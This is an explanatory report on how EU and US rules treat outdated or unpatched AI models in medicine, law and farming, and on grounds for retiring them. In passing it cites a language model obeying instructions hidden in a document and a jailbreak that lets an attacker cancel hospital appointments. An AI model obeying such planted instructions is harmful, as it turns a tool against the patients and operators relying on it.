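Products sold before 11 December 2027 are exempt from the support rules unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them later. Under the Cyber Resilience Act's recitals, an update that only reduces a security risk does not normally count as a substantial modification, so a manufacturer can repair an old product without losing the exemption. The AI Act has a similar exemption but no matching statement about retraining a model to make it more secure.

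### What a patch means when the fault is in the weights

A conventional patch replaces faulty code, but if a language model obeys instructions hidden in a document, the fault is spread across its weights and cannot be fixed by replacing a line. The manufacturer can put a filter in front of the model, retrain it, remove its access to other software or withdraw it. Only retraining changes the behaviour of the model itself, but it can cause regressions elsewhere and is the response most likely to raise the question of a significant design change.

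The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. This arguably covers a jailbreak that lets an attacker cancel hospital appointments. It doesn't cover a model that recommends a withdrawn pesticide, since no attacker is involved. An operator could therefore receive five years of security updates for a model whose medical, legal or farming knowledge was never updated.

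The Act also requires that products have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they reach the market. This standard is hard to meet with language models, which are rarely free of known jailbreaks. Manufacturers will probably have to argue that filters and limits on the model's access make the remaining weaknesses hard to exploit in the finished product.

A vendor can also make the repair, by releasing a new version of the language model that a regulated product relies on. Zhou notes that a large enough change in the product's behaviour may call for reassessment or a report to the regulator. The manufacturer may then have to show that its product still works, even if the new version contains a security fix it wanted.

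### Medical devices that can no longer be patched

Since March 2023, US law has required manufacturers of new internet-capable medical devices to submit a plan for finding and fixing security flaws. They must also release urgent patches outside the normal schedule. These requirements apply only to new applications, so they don't cover older devices whose manufacturers never submit another one.

In 2023 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, issued guidance on "legacy" devices, meaning those that cannot reasonably be protected against current cyber threats, whatever their age. Under the guidance, manufacturers should announce the end of support well in advance. After that date more of the responsibility passes to the hospital, which can replace the device, disconnect it from the network or accept the risk. The guidance is not binding, and it doesn't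 require hospitals to stop using a device when support ends.

Disconnecting an old scanner from the network can protect it from remote attackers, but it does not keep a frozen diagnostic model accurate when the patients or the disease change. It may also make errors harder to detect and fix by cutting off monitoring data and updates. A hospital therefore has to assess a device's security and its clinical accuracy separately.

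### Lawyers' duties to check the law

Lawyers must check the law, however old their research tool is. In US federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before filing a document. Their legal arguments must rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. The rule also applies when a lawyer later argues from the document in court. If a higher court overrules a precedent between the filing and the hearing, the lawyer can't keep relying on it as good law after learning of the change.

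The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies lawyers' general duties to generative AI. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. In June 2025 the High Court of England and Wales held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them.

A frozen model may correctly cite a real judgment that a later court overruled, because the later decision is not in its training data. As well as confirming that the case exists, the lawyer has to look it up in a citator, a database that records how later courts have treated each judgment. The lawyer also has to check that any statute cited was in force on the relevant date.

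This rule is strict in principle because it requires a fresh check for every filing. But how well it protects clients depends on how well the lawyer does the check, and a lawyer who finds an error has no general duty to report it to the tool's maker. No comparable professional duty protects people who ask a chatbot for legal advice and never consult a lawyer.

### Farm advice and machinery

Farm advice is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. US federal law forbids farmers from using a registered pesticide in a way that conflicts with its label, so a farmer who follows an outdated recommendation can break the law even if the software's maker has not. The US Environmental Protection Agency must review each registered pesticide at least every 15 years, but the software that recommends the pesticide has no review date.

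Machinery rules are stricter, but they are about physical safety. The Omnibus moved machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk regime, so the Commission must add equivalent requirements, including monitoring after sale, to the EU's Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. These will cover AI used as a safety component, such as a model that stops a harvesting robot when a person steps in front of it. They probably won't cover a model that only decides which weeds to spray, unless its failure could endanger someone. Tractors are regulated under a separate approval law.

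### Grounds for retiring a model

A rule could require operators to retire or review a model on a fixed date, or to act when its performance falls below a limit.

| Ground | What the operator needs | Main weakness | Closest existing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | A calendar | Removes models that still work and keeps failing ones until the date | End of security support, which does not end use |
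| Fixed review date | Recent cases with known right answers | The model can fail between reviews | AI Act certificates, valid for up to four or five years |
| Performance trigger | A steady supply of outcomes and a chosen limit | Slow or misleading if outcomes arrive late or treatment changes them | The AI Act's duty to correct, disable or withdraw a non-compliant system |

Expiry dates suit models whose facts go out of date on a known schedule, such as a tax assistant trained on one year's rates. They make less sense for an intensive-care model that may still rank patients accurately after nine years. An expiry date can also do harm if no better replacement is ready.

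Reviews at fixed intervals don't remove a model that still works. But, as with scheduled updates, a failure that starts at a random time lasts half the interval on average, which is six months with yearly reviews and two and a half years with a five-year certificate. Under the AI Act, only systems assessed by an outside body receive certificates, and providers of most systems on the list of sensitive uses, including research tools for judges, assess their own.

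A performance trigger can be much faster than a yearly review, but only with enough cases. Suppose a model's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. After 100 patients with the disease, the estimate of 80% has a standard error of 4 points, which is small enough to distinguish it from 90%. A small hospital that sees two such patients a week needs almost a year to reach 100, so its trigger may be hardly faster than a yearly review unless several hospitals pool their results.

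Input monitoring can fill part of this gap. Afdideh and colleagues tested a drift score on patient data from two hospitals. With batches of 500 patients, it flagged data from the second hospital every time and raised no false alarms on data from the first. It was much less reliable with batches of 25. Like the detector in the Toronto study, the score doesn't use outcomes, so it can't replace a performance trigger.

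Their system also shows why one limit may not be enough. In a simulated update, a sepsis model's sensitivity fell from 72.3% to 70.2%. The new version was still above the system's fixed minimum of 66%, but it was more than 1.5 points below the original model, so the system sent it to clinicians for review. Rotalinti and colleagues likewise recommend separate thresholds for warnings and action that depend on the model's use. For example, a missed diagnosis in triage usually matters more than an extra false alarm in screening.

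None of the US or EU rules described here sets a general expiry date for AI models or a numerical performance threshold below which an operator must retire one. A law firm's research tool or a farm-advice app can stay in service indefinitely without a mandatory review of its model. A US hospital can keep using a cleared device after its manufacturer stops supporting it, unless a recall or another order prevents it.

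The hardest case is when the model in use is failing and its replacement has failed its tests. In this situation, which Afdideh and colleagues included in their tests, their system rejects the new version and raises an alarm about the old one. The hospital then has to decide whether its staff can manage without either.
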